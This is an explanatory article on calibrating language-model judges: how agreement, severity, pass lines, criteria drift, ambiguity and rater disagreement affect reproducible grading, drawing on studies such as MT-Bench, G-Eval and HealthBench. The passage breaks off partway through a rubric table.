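# Calibrating model judges: using passing and failing examples to make quality grading reproducible

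## How does a model judge grade, and how is agreement between graders measured?

A model judge is a language model instructed to grade a text, usually one written by another language model. The literature calls this practice "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. The practice exists because much of what language models produce has no answer key. A short program can check a multiplication, but not whether a travel article engages its reader or a summary covers the points that matter. Older automatic measures, which count the words a text shares with a reference answer, also do poorly on such work. People can grade it, but slowly and at a cost. A model judge can grade any number of texts, each within seconds, and can explain its verdicts in writing.

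Developers use these verdicts to rank models on public leaderboards, to compare a new version with an old one and to supply a training signal. All of these uses assume that the grade belongs to the text. If a second call, a newer version of the judge or another company's model would have graded the same text differently, then the grade belongs partly to the grader. Calibrating a judge means bringing its standard into line with examples that already carry trusted labels. (Statisticians also use "calibration" for the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy, which is a different matter.)

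Two papers from 2023 shaped the practice of using models as judges. For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wrote 80 two-part questions, called MT-Bench, collected answers from six models, and had OpenAI's GPT-4 choose between pairs of answers. They asked 58 people, mostly graduate students, to do the same. On the pairs where neither side declared a tie, GPT-4 matched a human's choice 85% of the time, and two humans matched each other 81% of the time. In *G-EVAL*, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 score summaries of news articles. Its scores had a correlation of 0.514 with human ratings, compared with 0.474 for the best earlier automatic measure. The figures from both papers are now dated because they describe models several generations old, but the study designs remain more useful.

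### One grading call

A grading call is one request to a model. It contains the instructions, the item to grade, and a rule for how to write the verdict.

The instructions for a model judge can be brief, as in the MT-Bench prompt for scoring a single answer. This prompt tells the model to act as an impartial judge and consider six factors: helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It asks for a short explanation followed by a rating from 1 to 10 in double square brackets, but doesn't describe what a score such as 6 or 7 means. The question and answer come next, with marker lines showing where the answer begins and ends.

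G-Eval's prompt first describes the task and defines one criterion. Coherence, for instance, is scored from 1 to 5, and a coherent summary should build from sentence to sentence instead of being "a heap of related information". The prompt then lists a few evaluation steps, which the model generated beforehand from the task and the criterion: read the article and find its main points, compare the summary with them, and assign a score. The article and the summary follow, and the prompt ends with a blank line labelled "Coherence" for the model to fill in.

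The model then produces its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and selects one. In the MT-Bench format, the explanation comes before the rating, so the rating depends on what the explanation contains. An ordinary program then searches the reply for the double brackets and copies the number inside them. This search can fail when the model breaks the format. In a 2023 test, Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 did so in up to 3.8% of cases, while GPT-4 never did.

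Liu and colleagues read the score off differently. They had noticed that one digit tends to dominate, often 3 on a five-point scale, and that models return whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals, so that many texts tie. They therefore weighted each possible score by the probability the model gave it:

score = p(1) × 1 + p(2) × 2 + … + p(5) × 5

G-Eval averages the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model assigns to it. If the model puts 10% on a 2, 60% on a 3 and 30% on a 4, the text receives 3.2 instead of 3. GPT-4 did not expose its probabilities at the time, so G-Eval called it 20 times per text and used the share of calls that returned each score. The weighting modestly improved the correlation with human ratings, from 0.502 to 0.514.

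Many users need a decision more than a score. Either the judge writes "pass" or "fail", or a program compares the judge's score with a threshold. In both cases, the pass line is the level of quality at which the verdict changes from fail to pass. Setting the threshold at 7 out of 10 does not fix that level, because the judge still determines which texts get a 7.

### Why a second call can differ

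The selection of each token normally involves chance. A setting called temperature controls how much: at 1 the model draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, and at 0 it always takes the most probable one. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured the effect by giving two small OpenAI models the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times each at temperature 1. The flip rate is the share of runs that depart from the most common verdict:

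flip rate = 1 − (runs with the most common verdict) / (all runs)

The flip rate averaged 13.6%, but it varied widely between pairs. Half the pairs had rates of about 5% or less, while 28% of all pairs exceeded 20% and one reached 56%. A rate above 50% is possible because a tie counts as a third verdict. Yagubyan chose pairs in which both answers were good, so this was a stress test. The order of the two answers also varied at random between runs, which may explain some of the flipping. Taking a majority vote over repeated calls made the verdict more stable, and 11 calls were enough, on average, to reproduce the 50-call verdict with 95% probability.

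Yagubyan found that setting the temperature to 0, which should remove chance altogether, reduced the flipping but did not end it. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI laboratory Thinking Machines in September 2025, explains why. Computers round the results when they add numbers of very different size, so the order of the additions matters. For example, adding a huge number to 0.1 and then subtracting the same huge number gives 0, but cancelling the huge numbers first gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in batches. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is and can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. The resulting differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one the model picks, and the two replies can diverge from that token on.

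The laboratory asked one open model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and received 80 distinct replies. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they diverged, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the engineers rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected it, all 1,000 replies were the same, though generation was slower (42 seconds instead of 26 in one test). When a judge writes an explanation before its grade, there are many points where its replies can diverge in this way before it reaches the grade.

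Only whoever runs the model can make that repair. Someone who rents a judge from a provider, the company that supplies the model, may not even be able to set the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), a request that sets the temperature can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, which the company launched in October 2026 for high-volume work.

### Formats, panels and references

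So far the judge has mostly scored one answer at a time. It can also choose between two answers, or mark each criterion on a list as met or unmet. In the last case, a program then counts the criteria the answer meets, or passes the answer only if it meets them all.

Comparing two answers works well when the differences are small, since a ten-point scale may be too coarse to register them. Zheng and colleagues also expected single scores to shift more than comparisons when the judge model changes. But the number of pairs grows fast, from 45 per question with ten models to 4,950 with a hundred. A comparison also has no pass line, so one of two poor answers still wins. A judge can also pick a winner from two equally good answers, as Yagubyan's data show. When the two judges scored each answer separately on a ten-point scale, the average gap between the answers in a pair was 0.19 points for one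 judge and 0.36 for the other. Overall, neither difference was statistically significant, yet the same judges kept picking winners when asked to compare the answers.

Judges that compare answers can also show position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. In the MT-Bench study, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65% of a set of very similar pairs, and Claude-v1 did so for 24%. The usual remedy is to call the judge twice with the order swapped and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. The bias is smaller in many newer models, but some still show it. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers in spring 2026 and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from one half. The difference ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for the small open model Qwen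 3 8B.

Grading with a checklist splits one overall verdict into several smaller ones, so a reader can see which criteria failed. The grader still has to decide what counts as passing each criterion, such as how clear an argument must be to meet "the argument is clear".

In any of these formats, the grader can be one judge or a panel, in which several model judges grade the same text and a program combines their verdicts by vote or average. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) was an early proposal to use a panel of different models instead of a single large one. Repeated calls to one judge average out its chance variation but leave its standard unchanged; as *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, puts it, "replication sharpens a biased estimate". A panel brings in other standards, but if most of its members are lenient, the majority verdict will be lenient too.

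A judge's instructions can include a reference answer, which is a known good answer to the question being graded. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 an arithmetic problem about the cost of ten books, with one answer of $115 and another of $295. GPT-4 declared $295 correct, although it computed the right total, $280, when asked the question on its own. On a small set of such problems, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. It did so in 6 trials when told to solve the problem first, and in 3 when shown a reference answer that it had worked out beforehand.

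A reference example, by contrast, is a sample output shown with the verdict it should receive, and often the reason. It shows the grader what standard to apply rather than how to answer a particular question. A travel article has no reference answer, but an editor can supply three articles that pass and three that fail. Zheng and colleagues also tried a version of this, putting three sample judgements into the prompt (first answer better, second better, tie). GPT-4's consistency when the order of the answers was swapped rose from 65% to 77.5%, but calls cost four times as much. They kept the prompt without examples as their default, noting that "high consistency may not imply high accuracy".

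### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of items on which two graders give the same verdict. This percentage can be high even when the graders don't distinguish good answers from bad ones. Suppose two judges each pass 95 of 100 answers, and each fails five that the other passes. They agree on 90% of the answers. If each had instead picked 95 answers to pass at random, they would agree on 90.5% on average (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05), so the 90% is no evidence that they see the same faults.

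Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Write P for the share of items on which the graders agree and C for the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each verdict. Then

kappa = (P − C) / (1 − C)

Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it is equal to chance and negative when it is worse than chance. The two judges above have a kappa of about −0.05.

A percentage of agreement means little unless the reader knows how many verdicts were possible and how ties were handled. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that a judge with 85% agreement with humans has a chance-corrected agreement (kappa) of only about 0.48. They attributed the gap to chance, but chance can't explain most of it. Those two figures would require chance agreement of about 71%, whereas three verdicts (first better, second better, tie) used about equally often would give about 33%. The more likely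 cause is that their percentage excludes every pair that the humans called a tie, while kappa seems to include those pairs. The original MT-Bench figures are consistent with this explanation, since GPT-4 matched humans on 85% of pairs when ties were excluded and 66% when they were included, and 66% agreement with 33% expected by chance gives a kappa of 0.49. On RewardBench, whose labels contain no ties, Norman and colleagues found an average gap of only about 10 points.

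Kappa, in this form, takes two graders and unordered verdicts. Krippendorff's alpha handles any number of graders, tolerates missing grades, and can treat a 7 and an 8 as closer than a 2 and an 8. It works from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

Again 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Researchers often take 0.8 as the level to reach.

Alpha can also measure how well a judge agrees with itself, by treating repeated runs as separate graders. *Rating Roulette* (2025) used three runs on MT-Bench and found alphas of 0.265 for Llama 3.1, 0.507 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.563 for Qwen 3. Even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict on all three runs in just 61.3% of cases. The same judges were more consistent when grading summaries for coherence than for fluency, so consistency depends on what is being graded as well as on the judge. Later models can be far more consistent.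 *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three models score 15 items from Thai bar-exam essays three times at temperature 0. Each model's alpha with itself was 0.998 for Claude 4.6 Opus, 0.945 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro. Alpha between the three models was lower, from 0.76 to 0.82. The sample is small, but we would expect this pattern if each model has a fairly stable standard of its own.

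The same formulas measure different kinds of agreement, depending on which graders are compared. Comparing a judge with its own earlier run measures repeatability, comparing judges with one another measures inter-judge agreement, and comparing a judge with people measures human agreement. A high score on one does not guarantee a high score on the others. A judge that always preferred the first answer would have perfect repeatability. Norman and colleagues found a milder form of this in two real judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had repeatability above 0.95 but also a marked position bias.

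A judge's agreement with humans also depends on which humans it is compared with. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used 1,600 summaries rated by two groups of people. One model judge's scores had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with the ratings of three experts, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' pooled ratings were reliable, so they were not answering at random. They seem to have applied a different standard, and the experts' ratings predicted theirs no better than the judge's scores did.

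### Ranking and the pass line

Suppose two judges grade the same 100 answers. Judge A passes 80. Judge B passes 50, and all 50 are among the 80 that A passed.

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| **A fails** | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| **Total** | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 70 answers, the 50 that both pass and the 20 that both fail. By chance they would both pass 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% and both fail 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%, which makes 50%. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.4. (Alpha comes out a little lower, at 0.34, because it pools the two judges' verdicts before it works out chance and so treats their different pass rates as disagreement.)

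Two judges can rank 100 answers in exactly the same order and still have a kappa of only 0.4, because they draw the pass line in different places. If judge A passes the top 80 answers and judge B passes the top 50, they disagree on the 30 in between. The highest kappa they can reach at those pass rates is 0.4, even if either judge gets better at assessing quality. If B also passed the top 80, kappa would be 1.

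Another pair of judges might each pass 50 answers, only 35 of them the same. Each then passes 15 that the other fails, and both fail the remaining 35. They also agree on 70 answers, chance agreement is again 50%, and kappa is again 0.4. Their pass rates match, but they differ about which answers are better, so shifting a pass line would not help. Because kappa is the same in both cases, the pass rates are needed to distinguish them.

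Rank correlation looks at the order alone. Spearman's version, the one Liu and colleagues reported, replaces each grader's scores by places (first, second, third and so on) and computes the ordinary correlation between the two lists of places. With n items, no ties, and d for the difference between an item's two places, it is

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of all d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

A rank correlation is 1 when two graders put the items in the same order, −1 when their orders are reversed, and near 0 when their orders are unrelated. Kendall's tau is one such measure. It looks at every pair of items and subtracts the share that the graders put in opposite order from the share they put in the same order.

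Suppose one judge gives four answers 9, 7, 6 and 4, and another gives them 6, 4, 3 and 1. The order is identical, so rho and tau are both 1. Pearson's correlation, which uses the scores themselves, is also 1, because subtracting the same amount from every score does not change it. But if the pass mark is 6, the first judge passes three answers and the second passes only one. The second judge is more severe. Severity is a grader's steady tendency to score lower or higher than a reference grader. No correlation can show it, but the average difference between the two sets of scores, here three points, can.

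A judge's scores for individual essays can vary between runs while its average severity stays almost the same. In the essay-scoring study *LLM Judges as Raters*, changing the temperature from 0 to 0.7 moved the average score of each of 11 judges by no more than 9 points in 1,000, but the temperature setting accounted for 38 to 100% of the variation between repeated runs. Judges told to look for good work still differ widely in severity, which depends on what they count and where they set the threshold.

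*BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, checks its judge's grading of exam answers with several statistics because each one misses something. Correlations show whether the judge orders the answers as the human graders do, which matters when the goal is to rank systems. The average size of the error, in grade points, shows when a judge is always too strict. Kappa measures agreement on the decision that matters most to a German candidate, whether the paper reaches *ausreichend*, the lowest passing grade. The intraclass correlation estimates how reliable one human grader is alone and how reliable the human graders' average is, and so how much agreement anyone could fairly expect from a model.

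Published studies often report only correlation. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, found 13 studies that correlated a judge's scores with experts' scores, with results from 0.40 to 0.94 and a median of 0.69. Its authors advise readers to interpret correlation and agreement separately. A hospital cannot work out how many unsafe summaries a judge would let through from a correlation alone, even one of 0.94.

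### Passing good answers and failing bad ones

To do that, the hospital needs two error rates and a trusted set of verdicts to measure them against. These verdicts are usually held-out labels, which are human verdicts kept out of the judge's instructions and used only to test it. The judge's sensitivity is the share of good answers it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad answers it fails.

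The two judges in the table show why both are necessary. If B's verdicts are correct, A passes all 50 good answers, a sensitivity of 100%, but fails only 20 of the 50 bad ones, a specificity of 40%. If A's verdicts are correct, B passes only 50 of the 80 good answers, a sensitivity of 62.5%, but fails all 20 bad ones, a specificity of 100%. Kappa is 0.4 in both cases because it treats the two graders alike, so it cannot show which one is mistaken. Yet passing 30 bad answers has quite different consequences from rejecting 30 good ones.

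The two rates also determine how far a judge's overall pass rate misleads. If T is the true share of good answers, then, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) sets out,

observed pass rate = T × sensitivity + (1 − T) × (1 − specificity)

A judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80% passes 34% of a model's answers if 20% are good, and 83% if 90% are good. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes the general pattern, in which an imperfect judge scores weak models too high and strong models too low, shrinking the differences that an evaluation is meant to measure.

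When the two rates are known, one can solve the equation for T:

T = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The correction changes a raw figure of 34% to 20%, and 83% to 90%. The two rates it uses are estimated from a limited number of labels and may shift when the judge grades a different kind of text, so the corrected figure needs an error margin. The correction adjusts only the total, not the judge's verdict on each answer, so anyone who uses the judge to decide which answers to publish still has to set the pass line correctly.

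## Why do graders told only to look for "good quality" apply different standards?

A grader told only to pass "good" answers must decide which attributes count, how much weight to give each one, what words such as "clear" or "helpful" mean, and where to set the pass line. Careful graders can decide any of these differently and so reach opposite verdicts on the same text.

Suppose a customer tells an online shop that a new kettle arrived with a cracked lid and asks whether a replacement can come before Saturday. The shop's model drafts this reply, all of which is accurate: "Damaged items qualify for a free replacement. Open Orders, select the kettle, choose 'Report a problem' and upload a photo. We usually send replacements within two working days of approving the photo."

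### Four ways to disagree about one reply

The reply does not apologise. A grader who counts only whether the customer gets correct instructions will pass it, while one who also counts courtesy may fail it. They disagree because "good quality" does not specify which attributes count.

A grader's background affects which attributes come to mind. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) had experts, lay users and five language models write criteria for the same tasks in nutrition and mathematics teaching. The experts wrote about factual correctness and the misconceptions an answer might leave readers with. Lay users cared more about presentation and ease of use, and the models mostly wrote procedural checks on whether the answer met the task's immediate requirements. A model judge left to choose its own attributes may therefore miss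 the ones an expert would look for.

Two graders may consider the same attributes but weigh them differently. Suppose both give a reply 9 out of 10 for accuracy and 4 for courtesy, and both pass anything that averages 7 or more. The reply scores 8.0 (0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 4) and passes if the grader gives accuracy 80% of the weight, but scores 6.5 and fails if the grader weighs the two equally. Other graders don't average at all, and fail a reply for certain faults however good the rest is.

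Even if the graders agree to judge only whether the reply is helpful, they may mean different things by "helpful." One may find the reply helpful because it gives the customer the means to solve the problem, while the other objects that the customer asked whether the kettle would arrive in time for Saturday and the reply doesn't say.

Graders who agree on what "helpful" means can still disagree about how helpful a reply must be to pass. Two graders may both think that a reply with the correct steps but no delivery date is fairly helpful. But one, a manager clearing a backlog, might pass any reply that is safe to send, while the other, who is collecting exemplary replies for a training manual, might pass only those that need no editing.

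Disputes about meaning and disputes about the pass line correspond to ambiguity and vagueness, an old distinction that *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) applies to language models. A term is ambiguous if it has several distinct meanings, as "harmful" can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. It is vague if its meaning is clear but its boundary is not. For example, no particular height makes a person tall. Defining a term can remove its ambiguity but leave it vague. A policy that defines "harmful" as "emotionally distressing" still doesn't set how distressing a post must be to count as harmful.

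Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, devised a way to measure how much a verdict depends on the pass line. They had model judges decide whether an answer met a criterion under a conservative, a neutral and a permissive decision rule, and counted how often all three verdicts agreed. A verdict that changes with the rule suggests that the answer lies close to the pass line. In seven of eight settings, verdicts changed least often between rules when the judge wrote its verdict before its reasons.

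A bare "fail" does not show which kind of difference between graders caused it, and the remedy depends on the cause. If a grader fails the kettle reply for lacking an apology, lowering the pass mark will let that reply through, but also replies with worse faults.

### Criteria drift

Graders could avoid much of this by stating their standard in advance, but *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) found that people often can't, because they work out what they want while they grade. The researchers observed nine practitioners with experience of building systems with language models, who thought aloud as they spent up to 40 minutes building a set of automatic checks for outputs from GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model had been told to extract up to three well-known people or things ("entities") from each of 100 tweets, describe each entity in a sentence, and leave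 out hashtags.

Participants used a tool called EvalGen. A language model suggested criteria, which participants could edit, delete or add to. The tool then wrote several versions of a check for each criterion, some as code and some as prompts for a model judge. Meanwhile, participants graded outputs with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and EvalGen kept the version of each check that best matched their grades. Seven participants chose to start with the criteria, and two chose to grade 5 to 10 outputs first.

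Participants changed their criteria as they graded, an effect that Shankar and colleagues named *criteria drift*. Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants at first failed any output containing an entity that was not a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to lower the pass line and require only that most entities be proper nouns.

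Participants disagreed about what the ban on hashtags meant. Some outputs listed "Nike" where the tweet had "#Nike". One participant wanted Nike left out altogether, while another wanted it kept without the hash sign. EvalGen gave both of them the same check, which looked for the hash character and so matched the grades of only one. A participant also gave the criteria different weights, explaining that failure on some would be tolerable but failure on others never would be.

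The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they also needed to grade outputs to discover their criteria. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one of them said. Another thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 outputs before choosing criteria. A third twice failed an output that seemed acceptable, only to stay consistent with earlier grades. Human grades can therefore reflect a standard that the grader no longer holds.

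The study had nine participants, one task and short sessions, so it can't show how common drift is or whether more time would stop it. Shankar and colleagues doubt that it would. The participants had adapted their criteria to what this model produced, so a new model or prompt could bring new faults and start the process again. Szymanski and colleagues later observed drift too, when they compared criteria written from the prompt alone with criteria written after seeing outputs. In the second set, experts, lay users and models all wrote more about features of those outputs. The experts and lay users also responded to errors and gaps, but the models did not. A model asked to derive criteria from a batch of flawed replies may therefore write criteria that treat the flaws as normal.

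A model judge usually grades each text in a fresh call, without seeing the earlier ones, so it does not drift in this way, but the person who writes its instructions still can as they read outputs. If that person wrote the instructions before reading any outputs, the judge will apply their initial, unrevised standard to every text.

### Ambiguity collapse

A model judge has to return a verdict even when its instructions contain an ambiguous word, so it settles on one meaning. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the term *ambiguity collapse* for cases where a model does this with a term that has several legitimate meanings, bypassing the discussion through which people would normally settle or contest the meaning. With the kettle reply, the judge might take "helpful" to mean "gives correct steps", pass the reply, and explain that the customer now knows exactly what to do. That explanation is true,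 but it doesn't show that the reply would have failed on another reading, so a reader will probably assume that the verdict follows from the instruction.

Even a long, detailed rubric can have the same problem. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite OpenAI's rubric for a model judge that checks ChatGPT for political bias. The rubric relies on terms such as "legitimate viewpoints" and "valid justification", which people from different political traditions understand differently.

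Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that human graders also pick one meaning and move on, but they see three differences. A model applies its reading at a far larger scale, people tend to treat its output as the final answer, and, unlike with a court's interpretation of a law, there is usually no procedure for contesting it. The researchers also accept that a model often has to choose one reading to be useful.

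A team that wants consistent grades wants its model judge to use a single reading of "helpful". But nobody on the team chose the judge's reading or knows what it is, and a new model, or one from another provider, may use a different one. How often this happens in practice is not known, since *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* argues from cases and does not measure it.

The argument also affects how to interpret agreement between judges. Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss an experiment in which He and colleagues had a panel of models apply principles from the written rules that Anthropic uses in training. In 85% of scenarios, the models disagreed about what counts as "humanity's benefit". He and colleagues wanted to refine the rules until the disagreement disappeared. Gur-Arieh and colleagues reply that unanimity would be no improvement, and might be worse, because it would hide that other readings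 were reasonable.

An evaluator can reveal some of these hidden choices by giving the judge several paraphrases of the same policy. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content-moderation system that does this and refers a post to the policy's writers whenever the paraphrases lead to different verdicts.

### Disagreement under fixed criteria

Written criteria settle part of the standard, but people who share them still disagree. HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of medical conversations for testing models, includes 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians. Each verdict records whether a model's answer met one stated criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of 29,511 cases. They didn't have to choose which qualities to judge or how to weigh them, so their disagreements could come only from different views of what the criterion meant or how much was enough to meet it, or from mistakes.

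Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, tried to find out why. They scored each verdict as 1 (met) or 0 (not met) and fitted a model in which

verdict = overall average + effect of the physician + effect of the criterion + remainder

The variance of the verdicts then divides into three parts:

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
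| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Remainder | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

Differences in how strictly individual physicians grade explain very little of the disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven physicians with unusual pass rates, the share of disputed cases changed by only 0.06 percentage points.

Borgohain and Mariathas overestimate disagreement about particular cases because they attribute the whole remainder to it. The remainder also includes differences in quality between answers, which both physicians may have judged alike. The dispute rate gives a better estimate. With two graders per case, the variance due to disagreement is half the share of cases on which they split. That is about 0.11 out of a total of 0.18, or roughly 60%. Hardly any of this disagreement arises because some physicians are stricter than others overall.

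Disputes were most common over answers of middling quality. This is partly arithmetic, since an answer that half the physicians pass is necessarily disputed, but a smaller effect remained after Borgohain and Mariathas allowed for that. Missing information had a clearer effect. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled many of the conversations by type of uncertainty. Graders split on 28.0% of cases in which the conversation lacked context or used ambiguous phrasing, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. They split on about the same share, 13.4%, where the medicine itself was uncertain. Perhaps physicians can agree that an answer should admit an open medical question, but not on what it should assume about a patient whose age or medication isn't given. Even so, these labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

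Some criteria also divide people more than others. Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, had 12 people with a background in software engineering grade 24 explanations of why a program had failed, all written by a language model. Three model judges graded the same explanations. Each explanation could pass or fail on four criteria:

| Criterion | People's pass rate | Judges' average pass rate | Agreement between judges and people |
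|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the problem | 91% | 93% | 86% |
| Explains the cause clearly | 78% | 93% | 74% |
| Gives usable next steps | 90% | 96% | 88% |
| Is brief | 58% | 90% | 58% |

The judges and the people disagreed most about brevity, and the people also disagreed most about it among themselves. The 12 people never all gave the same verdict on an explanation's brevity, and on average only eight sided with the majority. They also rated brevity the hardest criterion to apply. The judges were far more lenient about length than the people were.

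Porbeck and colleagues conclude that the judges are a reliable substitute for people on the other three criteria, but their figures don't support this. A judge that passed every explanation would have agreed with people 91% of the time on identifying the problem, 78% on clarity and 90% on next steps, each higher than the judges' average. Kappa, calculated from the pass rates, lies between about −0.02 and 0.17 for every judge on every criterion. Most of the explanations were good, so there were few chances to test whether the judges could recognise a bad one. The evidence for the gap in pass rates on brevity is stronger.

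### Error and legitimate disagreement

Some of these differences are errors. If a grader fails the kettle reply because it doesn't ask for a photo, someone can point to the sentence that asks for one, and the grader will withdraw the verdict. But rereading the reply won't change the mind of a grader who fails it for lacking an apology, because that dispute is about whether the standard requires one.

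Evaluators usually test a judge by collecting several human verdicts on each item, taking the majority verdict as correct, and counting every departure from it as a mistake. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) show in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that this method loses information, because for many items a single rater may consider more than one verdict reasonable, a condition they call *rating indeterminacy*. If the form allows only "yes" or "no", the rater has to pick one, and the evaluator never learns that the other was acceptable too.

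If 100 people must choose whether to call a comment toxic, and 60 answer yes and 40 no, all of them may have been sure. Or 45 may have been sure it was toxic and 25 sure it was not, while the other 30 found both answers reasonable and split evenly. The difference matters to a moderator who wants to remove whatever people could reasonably call toxic, because 60% of people accept that label in the first case and 75% in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced answers cannot distinguish such cases unless raters have instructions for what to do when both answers seem reasonable.

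When both answers fit, models differ in which one they give, and this matters when choosing a judge. Guerdan and colleagues estimated how often a judge that gave the negative answer when forced to choose would also have accepted the positive one. For the fluency of summaries, the figure ranged from 10% to 53% across judges. A judge may therefore assess an item just as people do and still appear to disagree with them.

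Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks. The judge that looked best by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse in use than the one they selected by taking every reasonable answer into account. The size of this effect is uncertain because the human data contained only forced answers. They had to assume how often people would have accepted both answers, and they tried a range of assumptions. The models are also old by now, though the argument does not depend on them.

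Distinguishing error from disagreement requires each grader to judge the same case more than once. No HealthBench physician did so, so some of their disputes may be slips they would not repeat. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies by Jackson and colleagues, in which pathologists who examined the same slide twice repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time in cases of atypia, a borderline finding. If physicians who grade model answers are similarly inconsistent, much of their apparent disagreement comes from individual physicians varying in their own judgments.

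Only errors should be removed, because removing them brings graders closer to a standard they already accept. A grader who missed a sentence, for example, needs only to look again. Removing legitimate disagreement replaces one reasonable standard with another, and a majority vote does so without any reason for the change. If seven of ten graders don't care about apologies, the vote makes courtesy irrelevant to the grade, even if the shop's customers care about it a great deal. The vote also hides the disagreement from the shop, which should resolve it by setting a policy on courtesy.

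The shop still has to decide whether to send the reply, and it may rule that every answer to a complaint must include an apology. That rule would specify the task more fully, so passing a reply without an apology would be an error from then on. It wouldn't mean that the graders who had already passed the kettle reply were wrong. Guerdan and colleagues recommend specifying tasks more fully wherever possible, for example by adding a "maybe" option and saying when to use it. Where that isn't possible, they advise asking raters for every verdict they consider reasonable.

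## How far do written criteria settle the standard?

Written criteria replace the question "is this good?" with narrower ones, usually in one of two forms. An overall rubric describes each level of a scale, such as the six levels of a school essay score, and the grader weighs strengths against faults to pick the level that fits best. A checklist breaks quality into small yes/no items, and a program adds up their points. Whoever writes the checklist does the weighing in advance by deciding how many points each item is worth.

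### Making a vague criterion checkable

Suppose the shop with the cracked kettle tells its graders to pass replies that are "helpful". Because graders read that word differently, the shop replaces it with "the reply gives a delivery date". Anyone can check this by looking for a date, so graders who disagreed about "helpful" will now usually agree.

But the new criterion doesn't capture what the shop cares about. A reply that promises delivery on Friday meets it even if the writer never checked the stock. Most customers would prefer a reply that says "We can't deliver by Saturday, but our branch in your town will swap the kettle today", yet that reply fails. Graders applying this criterion could agree perfectly and still grade both replies wrongly.

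Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, list nine ways a rubric can fail. They call a criterion hackable if a bad answer can satisfy it, and rigid if it excludes good answers of an unexpected kind. A rubric can also omit something important, count the same thing twice or weight its criteria badly. To test the weights, they had GPT-5.5 play a panel of five experts and vote on whether each criterion was essential. They then compared the votes with the weights. In 10 of 48 rubrics written by experts, the criteria judged less essential tended to carry more weight. This shows that the rubric writers' priorities conflicted with the model's, but the model may be the one that is wrong.

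Aich and colleagues also calculate how cheaply an answer can fail on something essential. If every criterion carries positive points, an answer that fails one and meets all the others keeps

share of the score = 1 − (points for the failed criterion) / (all points)

A reply that meets nine of ten equally weighted criteria scores 90%, even if the one it fails is sending the customer to the right page for a replacement. The shop can prevent this by giving that criterion more points or making it mandatory.

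### How HealthBench turns physicians' judgement into points

HealthBench is a large example of the checklist form. It has 5,000 medical conversations and 48,562 criteria written by physicians, according to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a later medical benchmark. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians in 60 countries. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation of an open-source version, illustrates the scoring with an example about a woman with type 2 diabetes. Her doctor wants her to start insulin, and she is afraid of needles and low blood sugar.

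| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Explains why patients need insulin | +5 |
| Gives instructions for monitoring safety | +7 |
| Addresses the fear of needles | +6 |
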